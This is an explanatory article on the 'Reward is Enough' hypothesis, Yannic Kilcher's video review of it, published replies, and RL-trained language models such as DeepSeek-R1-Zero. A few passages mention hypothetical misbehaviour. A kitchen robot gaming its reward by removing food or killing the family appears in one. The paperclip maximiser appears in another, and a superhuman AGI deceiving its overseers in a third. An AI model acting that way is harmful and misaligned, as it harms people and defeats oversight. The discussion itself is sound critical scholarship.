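# Yannic Kilcher's review of the "Reward is Enough" hypothesis

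## The 2021 paper and what it claims

In 2021 the machine-learning YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published a 36-minute video explaining and criticising a paper from the AI company DeepMind. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued in *Reward is enough* that pursuing a single number, the reward, is enough to produce most if not all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. They also argued that it could lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human cognitive abilities. The course directory Class Central, in its listing *Reward Is Enough*, calls this a bold claim in a mix of philosophy, engineering and futurism.

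"Reward is Enough" also benefited from its authors' reputations. David Silver had led the work on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, and Richard Sutton had helped to found the field of reinforcement learning. The other two authors are Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. Early reactions were divided. In TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists*, a news article on the paper, the philosopher Patricia Churchland said she tended to see it as a milestone, while the data scientist Herbert Roitblat doubted that trial and error could achieve as much as the paper claims.

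### Agent, environment, reward and return

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it that responds to its actions, including the agent's own body if it has one. In a robot, for example, only the decision-making program is the agent, while the arms and cameras are part of the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action based on everything it has observed and done so far. The environment then returns a new observation.

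The environment's response to the agent includes a reward, a number that measures progress towards a goal at that moment. Silver and colleagues mean a scalar reward, which is one number per step, rather than a vector reward, which has a separate number for each objective. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a published reply, confirms that they mean a scalar reward, then disputes that choice.

Going after the reward of the present step alone would be short-sighted, so the agent's task is to maximise the return: the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less. With a discount γ between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

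Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

If the reward is the same number r at every step forever, and γ is below 1, this sum equals r/(1 − γ).

A kitchen robot with a discount factor of 0.9 could start tidying at once, putting things wherever there is room, and receive a reward of 1 per step forever. Its return would be 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. It could instead spend two steps opening cupboards to learn where things go, receiving no reward, and then receive 2 per step forever. Those rewards would give a return of 20 if they began immediately, but the two-step delay reduces it to 20 × 0.9² = 16.2. The behaviour with the higher return therefore includes learning where things go, even though the robot receives no reward for that knowledge itself.

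Learning is still the better choice if it takes six steps (a return of about 10.6), but not if it takes seven (about 9.6). With a discount of 0.5, even the two-step lesson is worse than tidying at once, returning 1 rather than 2. The calculation also doesn't explain how a robot that has only ever tidied would come to try the cupboards, and the paper has the same gap.

### The hypothesis

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that "intelligence, and its associated abilities, can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent in some environment. "Subserving" means that the abilities exist because they help the agent get reward.

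Sutton had earlier proposed the similarly named reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. It concerns which goals a reward can represent, whereas the reward-is-enough hypothesis concerns the abilities that come with pursuing any one goal. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Sutton's version was informal, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) builds a formal treatment from it. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Sutton said that he took many years to become comfortable with the idea, and that he would keep the single number as a "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

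"Reward is Enough" relies mainly on two examples, a squirrel and a kitchen robot, to make its hypothesis intuitive. In the first, a squirrel acts to keep its hunger down. To do that well, it has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them, decide where to bury them and remember the places. It also has to bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are, which takes some social intelligence. In the second, a robot is rewarded only for the kitchen's cleanliness, as judged, for instance, by a person who inspects the room now and then. To score very well, the robot would need to recognise a dirty pan under glare or half hidden behind a bowl, and follow conversation closely enough to predict the next mess. It might do better still by persuading small children to make less mess.

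The more usual approach in AI is to give each ability its own objective. Vision researchers train systems to label objects, and language researchers train them to parse sentences or judge sentiment. Silver and colleagues object that such objectives describe what an ability does but not why an agent would have it. An animal, for example, classifies crocodiles so that it can avoid being eaten. They add that abilities developed under separate objectives must then be combined, which they consider an unsolved problem, whereas abilities that develop in pursuit of a single goal are already integrated.

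### From reward to abilities

For each ability, "Reward is Enough" describes an environment in which the ability brings in more reward, and concludes that an agent that maximises reward there will have it. This argument explains more in some cases than in others.

"Reward is Enough" concedes most on knowledge, some of which it says must be innate. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Innate knowledge by definition cannot come from experience, so evolution provides it in animals and designers provide it in machines. But there is far more to know about the world than any agent can store, so each agent must learn what its own life requires. A human born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and building with ice, while one born in Africa needs to know about lions and building with mud.

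The rival approach to perception is supervised learning, which trains a system on labelled examples to make as few classification errors as possible. "Reward is Enough" credits this approach with considerable success but argues that it overlooks how the consequences of an error depend on an animal's situation. Mistaking a crocodile for a log is more dangerous for a swimmer than for a walker. Turning the head to check for a predator also takes time and energy, and much perception is itself a kind of action, as when someone feels for an object in a pocket. Return accounts for all of these factors and needs no labels.

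Researchers often formalise social intelligence as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Silver and colleagues instead take one agent's point of view and treat all the others as part of its environment. An agent that anticipates and influences the others will usually collect more reward. If it can't tell in advance what kind of opponent it faces, it has to hedge, and if its opponents learn, it may have to bluff or randomise. Silver and colleagues also claim that a reward maximiser has an advantage over equilibrium play because it can exploit the mistakes of weak opponents, while an equilibrium strategy assumes good play or guards against the worst case.

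"Reward is Enough" acknowledges that one objective, predicting text in a large corpus, had already brought progress on language problems that linguists and engineers used to tackle one by one. It expresses doubt that this objective would produce language in its full richness. People talk to get things done, as when a salesperson adapts what they say to sell more or a politician to win votes. They also talk while carrying awkward furniture together, and they sometimes need words for a situation that no corpus contains, such as a new disease. The paper argues that an agent that gets food only if it can follow directions, negotiate and keep up long relationships would be under pressure to learn all these uses of language.

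"Reward is Enough" describes generalisation as something that happens within a single life, whereas the term usually means transferring a solution from one task or data set to another. A fruit-eating animal meets a new tree every day, and one season it may be injured or face a drought. Its experience isn't divided into labelled tasks, so it does well only if what it learned from earlier trees helps with the next.

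"Reward is Enough" contrasts imitation with behavioural cloning, where a system copies a teacher's recorded actions. A baby watching its mother has no such record. It must work out how her body corresponds to its own, often with her hands out of sight, and it may do better to copy which food she chooses than how her muscles move. It should also avoid copying some of what it sees. The paper extends the idea as far as a person who sees a log lying across a stream and thinks of building a bridge, but presents this part as speculation.

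"Reward is Enough" defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts. Other researchers have formalised it as performance across a set of environments, but Silver and colleagues think a single environment is sufficient if it is rich enough. An animal that maximises a single reward over a lifetime in the natural world has to forage, fight and flee, each at the right time. An artificial agent rewarded only for its battery life might face an equally wide range of subgoals.

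### Three claims of different strength

After discussing the abilities, "Reward is Enough" turns from the problem an intelligent agent solves to the kind of agent that might solve it. Kilcher's criticism comes at this point, according to Class Central's list of the video's chapters. This is a natural place for it because the paper makes three claims, and evidence for one may do little to support another.

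The descriptive claim is that one can describe intelligent behaviour as reward maximisation. It appears in the hypothesis's phrase "can be understood as" and in the account of the squirrel. This claim is weak on its own because, as Silver and colleagues point out, somebody can devise a reward for any behaviour that makes that behaviour the best one. For example, an agent rewarded for each grammatical sentence maximises its reward by producing grammatical sentences. Silver and colleagues say they mean something "much stronger", namely that abilities arise from rewards that don't specify them.

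"Reward is Enough" makes a sufficiency claim, that maximising reward in a rich environment requires intelligence. Its introduction states this most plainly, saying that in complex environments "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". Its discussion of general intelligence ends with the same claim. The claim is about the best behaviour, and it holds only where there is no unintelligent way to score well. In a kitchen with one button that cleaned everything, the perfect robot would press the button. The argument therefore depends on the richness of the environment. Sutton's explanation makes the claim sound close to a truism. He told Hanson in the AIhub conversation that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

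The practical claim, that RL agents could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), is much riskier. "Reward is Enough" suggests in its abstract that powerful RL agents "could constitute a solution to artificial general intelligence". In the section on such agents, it calls this a conjecture and says that, if correct, it offers a "complete pathway" to AGI. The paper argues that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to increase its cumulative reward, it must eventually develop any ability its environment repeatedly calls for. But a learner can settle on a mediocre habit and stop improving, like the robot that tidies at once and never opens a cupboard.

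Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They say the speed of learning will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the algorithm's built-in biases, and they grant that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Sutton was even more careful in conversation. When Hanson complained that the paper had nothing on how an agent builds models of the world, he answered, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He was defending the sufficiency claim, but his answer is hard to reconcile with talk of a complete pathway unless that pathway includes algorithms nobody has yet found, which the paper allows for.

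### What the authors offer in support

The paper reports no new experiment and proves no theorem. Lecture slides titled *Reward is Enough* from McGill University, where Precup is a professor, describe the paper as a "thought experiment" and suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might have been a better title.

"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main evidence. Earlier Go researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, using different methods for each, and had found it very hard to combine the results. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned all of those skills together, including opening sequences new to human players, and it learned to play safe when ahead. The same algorithm, trained on chess, learned to handle king safety and piece mobility. The paper also cites agents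 that learned to navigate in Atari video games, and robot arms that learned to separate and regrasp objects when rewarded only for a successful grip.

These results are good evidence that one sparse reward can produce many skills that nobody specified. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike a kitchen. Silver and colleagues concede that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals face. According to the McGill slides, the natural world is rich enough for the hypothesis, but most environments in RL research are "definitely NOT".

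### Answers to expected objections

"Reward is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward may matter little, so general intelligence might not require a carefully designed one. Its example is an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well, the agent would have to find pebble beaches and understand how tides move stones. It might then quarry and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help, invent better machinery and eventually run a pebble-collecting corporation. The example supports the sufficiency claim well but the practical claim much less, because nothing in the reward an agent gets for picking up stones on a beach indicates that running a corporation would bring more.

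"Reward is Enough" leaves the choice of environment open. It claims that different environments will produce different and perhaps incomparable kinds of intelligence, just as human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture.

"Reward is Enough" argues that prediction and the search for patterns in data help an agent understand its experience but give it no principle for choosing actions. Supervised learning from human examples can mimic people, but may be confined to what people already do. The paper treats evolution as a case of its own hypothesis, with reproductive success as one possible reward among many. It also argues against relying on a large fixed data set. Recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show anyone how to build a nut harvester, whereas an agent that acts in the world can test its beliefs and look for the particular knowledge it lacks.

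Silver and colleagues have the most difficulty with the objection about data efficiency. A reward of one number per step gives an agent very little to learn from, and TechTalks noted at the time that an RL agent might need centuries' worth of play to master a computer game. Silver and colleagues respond that the reward need not be the only thing an agent learns from. Many RL agents learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from the present situation. In chess the reward stays at zero until the last move, but the estimate rises and falls throughout the game, and the agent can learn from each change. Agents can also learn to predict their observations and plan with those predictions, or watch what other agents do. The paper leaves open whether these methods make learning fast enough in an environment as complex as the real world. Silver and colleagues write that simplifying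 assumptions may only side-step the difficulty, and they invite other researchers to join them in facing it.

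## Kilcher's video: his explanation and his criticism

Kilcher had been explaining reinforcement learning (RL) papers on YouTube for about four years when he reviewed "Reward is Enough". He has a doctorate in AI from ETH Zurich and helped start the show Machine Learning Street Talk. When DagsHub interviewed him for *Simplifying Complex Ideas with Yannic Kilcher*, he was also chief technology officer of DeepJudge, a startup that builds language software for legal documents. He said in the interview that his channel grew out of some obscure papers he had to read on how an RL agent could learn to plan, and that he thought a video might help the next person who had to read them. A list of his videos on Hugging Face includes an August 2017 commentary on one such paper.

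He had also reviewed work on what intelligence is, in a 2020 series on "On the Measure of Intelligence" by the AI researcher François Chollet. According to another list on Hugging Face, the third part, from 26 June, went through Chollet's formal definition of intelligence. The fourth, from 3 July, covered the ARC challenge, a set of 1,000 tasks that Chollet proposed as a test of machine intelligence. On 30 April 2021, the same year he reviewed "Reward is Enough" and its "complete pathway" to AGI, Kilcher posted a review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think". In that paper, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns against overconfidence about AI and discusses the field's repeated cycles of optimism and disappointment.

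Kilcher's video on "Reward is Enough" has seven chapters and largely follows the paper's order. After an introduction, he explains reward maximisation, then the hypothesis, then the abilities that Silver and colleagues derive from it. He interrupts the explanation with a chapter called "My Criticism", then turns to reinforcement learning as a way of maximising reward. He comments further in the last chapter, "Discussion, Conclusion & My Comments".

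Class Central mentions "critical perspectives" in its summary of the video but doesn't say what Kilcher objected to or what he granted. The order of the chapters doesn't settle the matter either. His criticism comes right after the discussion of the abilities, so he may have been disputing the sufficiency claim or the descriptive one. But he could equally have been objecting to the practical claim, on the grounds that the abilities sound plausible but nobody has shown how an agent would learn them.

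Kilcher's comments on other work show that he doesn't mind a paper without experiments. In February 2021 he reviewed the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's proposal for a vision system called GLOM. In the transcript on Hugging Face, he complains that Hinton leaves parts of the training objective unspecified and that there is "lots to figure out". He still calls the ideas very cool, says "I love idea papers", and recommends reading the paper.

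Kilcher was less generous about ideas when he spoke to DagsHub about machine learning papers in general. He said that having an idea and making it work are "two entirely different things", and that making it work is usually the difficult part. The same distinction separates the sufficiency claim from the practical one, although Kilcher was not talking about "Reward is Enough".

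## Objections published in 2021 and 2022, and the replies

Three of the published replies to "Reward is Enough" have "reward is not enough" in their titles but make different objections. One author thinks the hypothesis is empty, while another group would accept much of it if the agent's reward were several numbers instead of one.

### Circularity

Herbert Roitblat, who had doubted the paper when it came out, published a full critique in July 2021. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he reduces the paper to three propositions: maximising reward produces intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and maximising reward is the measure of success. Together they amount to the claim that maximising reward produces the ability to maximise reward. Roitblat compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing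 property.

The charge is fair against the descriptive claim. If somebody can devise a reward to fit any behaviour, finding one that fits explains nothing. Roitblat borrows an example from Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, in which a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner had to assume that the person had been rewarded in the past for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting, but he would have assumed the same if the person had said "hideous" or "let's get some lunch". A reader commenting on a post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, made the complaint more bluntly, saying that one could replace reward with physics throughout *Reward is Enough* and keep all the supporting arguments.

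The comparison with physics is unfair to the sufficiency claim, because everything obeys physics, including stones, while very few things maximise reward in a rich environment. Sutton told Hanson that a general reward maximiser is intelligent almost by definition, but he was talking only about the word "intelligence". Whether the best kitchen robot needs to follow conversation depends on facts about kitchens. If the family's talk turned out to be useless for predicting mess, the robot could do without that skill, and Silver and colleagues would be wrong about it. Their claim isn't circular, because it could be false in this way.

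Sutton also told Hanson why he wanted such a definition. According to AIhub, he referred to the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system computes, and why, from how it does so. Sutton thinks AI researchers spend too much time on the "how", arguing over neural networks and symbolic rules, and too little on "what the hell are we doing?" He offers maximising reward as an answer to that question, not as an explanation of any mechanism.

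Roitblat has a better argument against the idea that abilities exist because they bring reward. An ability could be a by-product of another ability that did bring reward. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against finding a purpose for every feature of an animal, using the example of the decorated triangular spaces between the arches of St Mark's in Venice. The spaces look like part of the design, but they were an automatic result of choosing arches. By-products of this kind would weaken the paper's account of animals, but an artificial agent might still need such an ability to score well.

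In *Reward is not enough* (2022), Glukhov, an AI researcher at the bank JPMorgan Chase, describes people who don't seem to maximise reward. The typical innovator can expect to gain almost nothing, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit. The typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime from honest work. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the sufficiency claim concerns the best behaviour for a given reward, so people who choose badly don't refute it. Replying that innovators and criminals want something other than money is riskier, because Chomsky objected to inferring an unseen reward from every puzzling choice.

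Glukhov also calls the hypothesis a modern version of radical behaviourism, with states and actions in place of stimuli and responses. Silver and colleagues had tried to answer this objection in advance by pointing out that their agents build and use internal states. Glukhov replies that Skinner never denied internal states but gave them only a minor role. When Hanson made the same suggestion, Sutton replied that RL researchers study the algorithms inside the mind, which the behaviourists refused to discuss, though he admitted that he hadn't studied the old controversy carefully.

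The practical claim isn't circular, because RL agents could fail to reach AGI. Roitblat objects to it because the paper leaves out the method. He compares the paper to telling people that accumulating money is enough to become wealthy.

### What evolution and designers supply

The journalist Ben Dickson had made a more sympathetic version of this complaint in June 2021, in TechTalks' *Evolution, rewards, and artificial intelligence*. He accepts that reward is enough in theory, because natural selection produced human intelligence with survival as the only reward. In practice, he sees a trade-off between the complexity of the environment, the design of the reward and the design of the agent. Kilcher makes a similar, general remark about how hard it is to make ideas work.

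Dickson argues that repeating evolution in a computer would be very difficult. Simulating it from four billion years ago would need enormous computing power and a description of the early Earth that nobody has. Starting from eight million years ago would shorten the run, but the programmers would have to describe millions of species that had evolved together. Dickson guesses that anything coarser than a quantum-scale simulation would be inaccurate. That seems far too strict, and a reader replied that the simulation needs only the parts of the world that affect the learner. Silver and colleagues don't propose to repeat evolution anyway.

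Dickson's points about the kitchen robot are more persuasive. People designed drawers, door handles and cupboards for human hands, so a robot with a very different body will struggle with things that people find easy, such as getting past an overturned chair. Conversation is even harder, because speakers leave out whatever they expect a fellow human to know. Even the reward is hard to define, because a robot rewarded for a cleaner kitchen could simply remove all the food. Designers can help by building in knowledge or correcting the robot as it learns, but Dickson considers this cheating on the reward-only approach. He thinks even giving the robot limbs and a camera builds in prior knowledge.

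"Reward is Enough" treats the body as part of the environment and allows for innate knowledge, so designers can supply some of what an agent needs without contradicting the hypothesis. But the more they supply, the less of the agent's final ability the reward explains. Roitblat makes this objection about AlphaZero, whose designers gave it the rules, a way to represent the board, a method for searching possible moves and an output limited to moves in the game. It never had to discover that players take turns or that it shouldn't throw the board on the floor. Roitblat concludes that reward can select among the available alternatives but can't create them, just as a mouse in a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat.

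This objection is right about wings but not about strategies. AlphaZero's designers supplied the legal moves but not the opening sequences that surprised human players. A small set of actions can combine into an enormous number of behaviours. An agent that can press the keys of a keyboard could in principle write any program, though it might never find a good one by trial and error.

A defender can also say that reward produced the innate equipment too, over evolutionary time. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander doubts that evolution is a case of RL. Nobody hands out rewards in nature, and it isn't clear whether an animal with twenty weak offspring should score higher than one with three strong ones. A mutation that raises fertility but makes animals sensitive to heat may look like a success for many generations, until a heatwave kills all the descendants. If Alexander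 is right, evolution still shows that a simple selection process can produce intelligence, but it is weaker evidence that an RL agent will.

Alexander mainly asks whether RL agents can learn to design RL agents. People can, so an AGI should be able to as well. He imagines an environment that gives an agent a fixed number of keystrokes to write the code of a new agent, then gives it a reward equal to the new agent's quality. The keystroke limit stops the agent from churning out simple agents for quick rewards. However, the environment needs a measure of quality, and no computer can calculate the best-known candidate exactly. In 2021 Alexander doubted that the RL agents of the time would achieve anything dramatic in this environment. He presents his proposal as a test of the practical claim, not as a refutation.

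### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, first released in December 2021, Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors agree that a scalar reward is enough for learning and imitation, and even for a basic form of language. But they argue that an agent outside a board game usually has several conflicting objectives. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection, writing that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and his co-authors reply that some good compromises cannot be reached with any set of weights.

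Suppose a household scores the kitchen robot's work each night for cleanliness and for quiet, from 0 to 1. If the robot scrubs until morning, the scores are (1, 0). If it stands still, they are (0, 1). A short, careful tidy gives (0.4, 0.4), which many households would prefer. Now combine the scores, with weight w on cleanliness and 1 − w on quiet:

- scrubbing: w
- standing still: 1 − w
- short tidy: 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4

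The short tidy never wins, because its weighted sum is always 0.4, while the other two outcomes score w and 1 − w, one of which is always at least 0.5. If the short tidy scored (0.6, 0.6) instead, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. At (0.4, 0.4), it lies below the straight line joining the other two outcomes, and a weighted sum is never highest at such a point.

But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the robot's reward is the smaller of its two scores, scrubbing and standing still both earn 0 and the short tidy earns 0.4. That reward is still one number, so the example counts against linear weighting but not against scalar reward. Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge in their post that a non-linear formula can solve the problem, then describe its drawbacks. A robot that is quiet at two in the morning may be noisy at four, so somebody has to keep both totals and give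 the reward only at the end of the night. Learning from such rare rewards is slow. The robot's best next move may also depend on the totals so far, so it needs to see them, and then it might as well learn from them directly.

The formula can also give different answers depending on whether it is applied to average scores or to each night's scores. Suppose the robot tosses a coin each night to decide between scrubbing and standing still. Its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), so the smaller is 0.5, which beats the short tidy. But on any one night its smaller score is 0. A household that cares about monthly averages would want the coin, while one that needs every night to be bearable would want the short tidy. A robot that receives only the smaller score each night will never learn to please the first household. Rewarding it once a month, based on the monthly averages, would solve this but make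 the rewards even rarer.

Vamplew and his co-authors also argue that separate scores make it easier for an agent to adapt. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car trained on one fixed mixture of speed, comfort, safety and fuel use must learn again, while a car that receives the four scores separately can switch at once if it has already learned to drive under many mixtures. In their post, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that a scalar agent with a model of the world could keep that model, though it would still need time to learn the new reward.

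Sutton had told Vamplew's group in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". He gave Hanson the example of someone who wants both a fancy car and a nice place to live but can't afford both. In Sutton's view, this person is choosing between strategies for getting one ultimate reward, and people make such choices all the time. But making the choice shows only that the person can rank the options at that moment. Vamplew and his co-authors point out that the brain values food more as hunger rises and drink more as thirst rises, so there is no fixed exchange rate between the two. This isn't decisive either, since a single reward can depend on how hungry the animal is. Vamplew's group acknowledges that its practical points don't count against a theoretical hypothesis.

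Vamplew and his co-authors are most worried about safety. Silver and colleagues present the pebble collector that ends up running a corporation as an encouraging example, but Vamplew and his co-authors compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all resources to make paperclips. Glukhov makes a similar point with the kitchen robot, which could keep the room clean for ever by destroying the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. He argues that people can't let a robot learn by trial and error that it must not kill, so they have to impose that rule from outside.

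These examples are poor objections to the sufficiency claim. A machine would have to be extremely capable to enslave humanity, so the paperclip story assumes that claim. Glukhov's robot comes closer to a counterexample, because the robot no longer needs to follow conversation or persuade children once the family is gone. The examples are much stronger as reasons not to build AGI around one simple reward, and Vamplew and his co-authors are right to complain that a paper calling for AGI doesn't discuss the danger.

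It is less clear that using several rewards would solve the problem. An agent with a separate score for each objective could explain that it turned left because this halved the risk of hitting someone, though it took a few seconds longer. It could also notice an unfamiliar trade-off and ask a person what to do. But its designers would still have to think of the right objectives. In the preprint of *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew and his co-authors admit that their approach wouldn't guarantee control of a superhuman AGI, which might deceive the people overseeing it.

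### What a reward can express

Whether a reward can express every goal is partly a mathematical question. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies it for small, fully specified environments. Singh and Precup co-wrote both this paper and "Reward is Enough". In the paper's setup, a designer must convey a task to a learning agent through rewards alone. The task may be a set of acceptable policies (rules that give an action for each state), a ranking of policies, or a ranking of particular sequences of events. The reward must be Markov, meaning that it depends on the current step and not on what happened earlier. The paper proves that, for each kind of task, there are some examples that no Markov reward can express.

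Their clearest case has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Call the rewards in the first room a for red and b for blue, and those in the second room c for red and d for blue. Each round trip then earns:

- red then blue (acceptable): a + d
- blue then red (acceptable): b + c
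- red then red (unacceptable): a + c
- blue then blue (unacceptable): b + d

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks c and d by the same factor. For the same reason, no rewards work for the opposite task, pressing the same colour in both rooms.

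The reward lacks memory. In DeepMind's summary of the work, Abel and colleagues describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going. If the state includes the robot's last move, a reward can take that into account. In "Reward is Enough" the reward comes from the environment, and an environment can keep such a record. The result therefore applies to a standard, narrow form of reward and doesn't refute the hypothesis.

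The limits that Abel and colleagues found still matter to people who design rewards. When they drew sets of acceptable policies at random in environments with a handful of states, they nearly always found some sets that no Markov reward could express, especially when the policies in a set differed widely. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal near a fire on a floor where it slipped 35% of the time. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire didn't quite produce the very cautious routes they wanted, but a reward from the algorithm did. Even when a designer can express a task in each of two environments separately, there may be no single reward that works in both, which is a problem for anyone who wants to sell the same robot for use in many kitchens.

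A year later, in December 2022, Michael Bowling, John Martin and two of the same researchers, Abel and Dabney, asked what goals must be like for Sutton's reward hypothesis to hold. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, they treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between histories. They then give five conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: for any two options, the goal favours one or is indifferent between them.
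2. Transitivity: preferences don't go round in circles.
3. Independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
5. Temporal indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed discount for that step, and changes nothing else about the preference.

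They prove that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, ranks the histories the same way. If preferences meet only the first four, a reward can still be defined as the value each step adds, but calculating it may require the whole history up to that point.

The theorem helps to show which axioms the earlier disagreements are about. The two-button task violates the fifth axiom, because the better button in the second room depends on the choice made in the first. The household that cares about average scores violates independence. It is indifferent between a robot that always scrubs and one that always stands still, since the smaller score is 0 for both. But when each option is mixed with an even chance of standing still, the household prefers the mixture that includes scrubbing. A household that would accept no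 risk to a child, however small, for any amount of cleanliness violates continuity. Whether one number is enough for these households depends on whether their preferences are reasonable, which mathematics can't decide. Bowling and his co-authors note that people often behave irrationally, but they distinguish people's goals from how they pursue them.

None of this shows that an agent with an expressible goal will develop perception or language, and the authors state that their subject is Sutton's earlier hypothesis. They do mention one connection. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, in nearly the same words that Sutton used with Hanson. If that definition is right, and if rewards can express all goals, then solving RL is enough to build AI. But solving RL in this sense means being able to maximise whatever reward expresses the given goal.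 The theorem does not support the bolder idea that an agent could become generally intelligent by collecting pebbles.

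## What language models trained with rewards show about the hypothesis

"Reward is Enough" used board games, a squirrel and an imagined kitchen robot as examples. Developers have since used RL to train language models. These models test the hypothesis on a larger scale, but the results are harder to interpret because a model's abilities could come from either of two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text, and it then learns from rewards.

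A defender of the hypothesis can treat pretraining as a substitute for the innate knowledge that Silver and colleagues allow. But their example of such knowledge was a newborn gazelle running from a lion, while developers train these models on more text than any person could read. Roitblat's complaint about how much AlphaZero's designers supplied applies far more strongly to these models. The models can still show how much reward adds and what has to be in place before it adds anything.

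### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe applying RL directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual second stage, in which a model learns to copy worked examples.

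The model was trained with verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes. For a maths problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known answer. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model also got a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, but nobody graded the reasoning.

For each question the model produced 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared each answer's reward r with the rewards of the whole group:

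advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0 (leaving out the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

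On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Accuracy reached 86.7% when the model answered each problem several times and gave its most common answer. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the work, lists 71.0% instead of 77.9%, but even the lower figure is more than four times the starting accuracy.

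As training went on, the model wrote longer answers, checked its own steps and tried other approaches when one failed. At one point it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often while reconsidering its work. Guo and colleagues had not asked for any of this, which makes it a good example of what Silver and colleagues meant by abilities arising from a reward that doesn't specify them.

The pretraining data complicates the example. Guo and colleagues say that it contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure allowed the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. The RL training also used about 5.3 million answers (10,400 steps with 512 answers each), so the objection about data efficiency still applies.

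The choice of base model strongly affects the results. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, the same kind of training brought a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, to only 47.0% on the AIME, while training it to imitate DeepSeek's finished model, R1, brought it to 72.6%. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, with different pretraining, reached 56.4% through RL.

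### Whether reward creates abilities or draws them out

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that this kind of training mostly draws out what the base model can already do. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

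In a hypothetical test of ten problems, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. After RL, it always solves eight and never solves the other two, so its pass@1 rises from 5% to 80%. With 128 attempts per problem, the RL-trained model would still solve eight, but the base model would almost certainly solve all ten, since its chance of failing a given problem every time is 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.1%.

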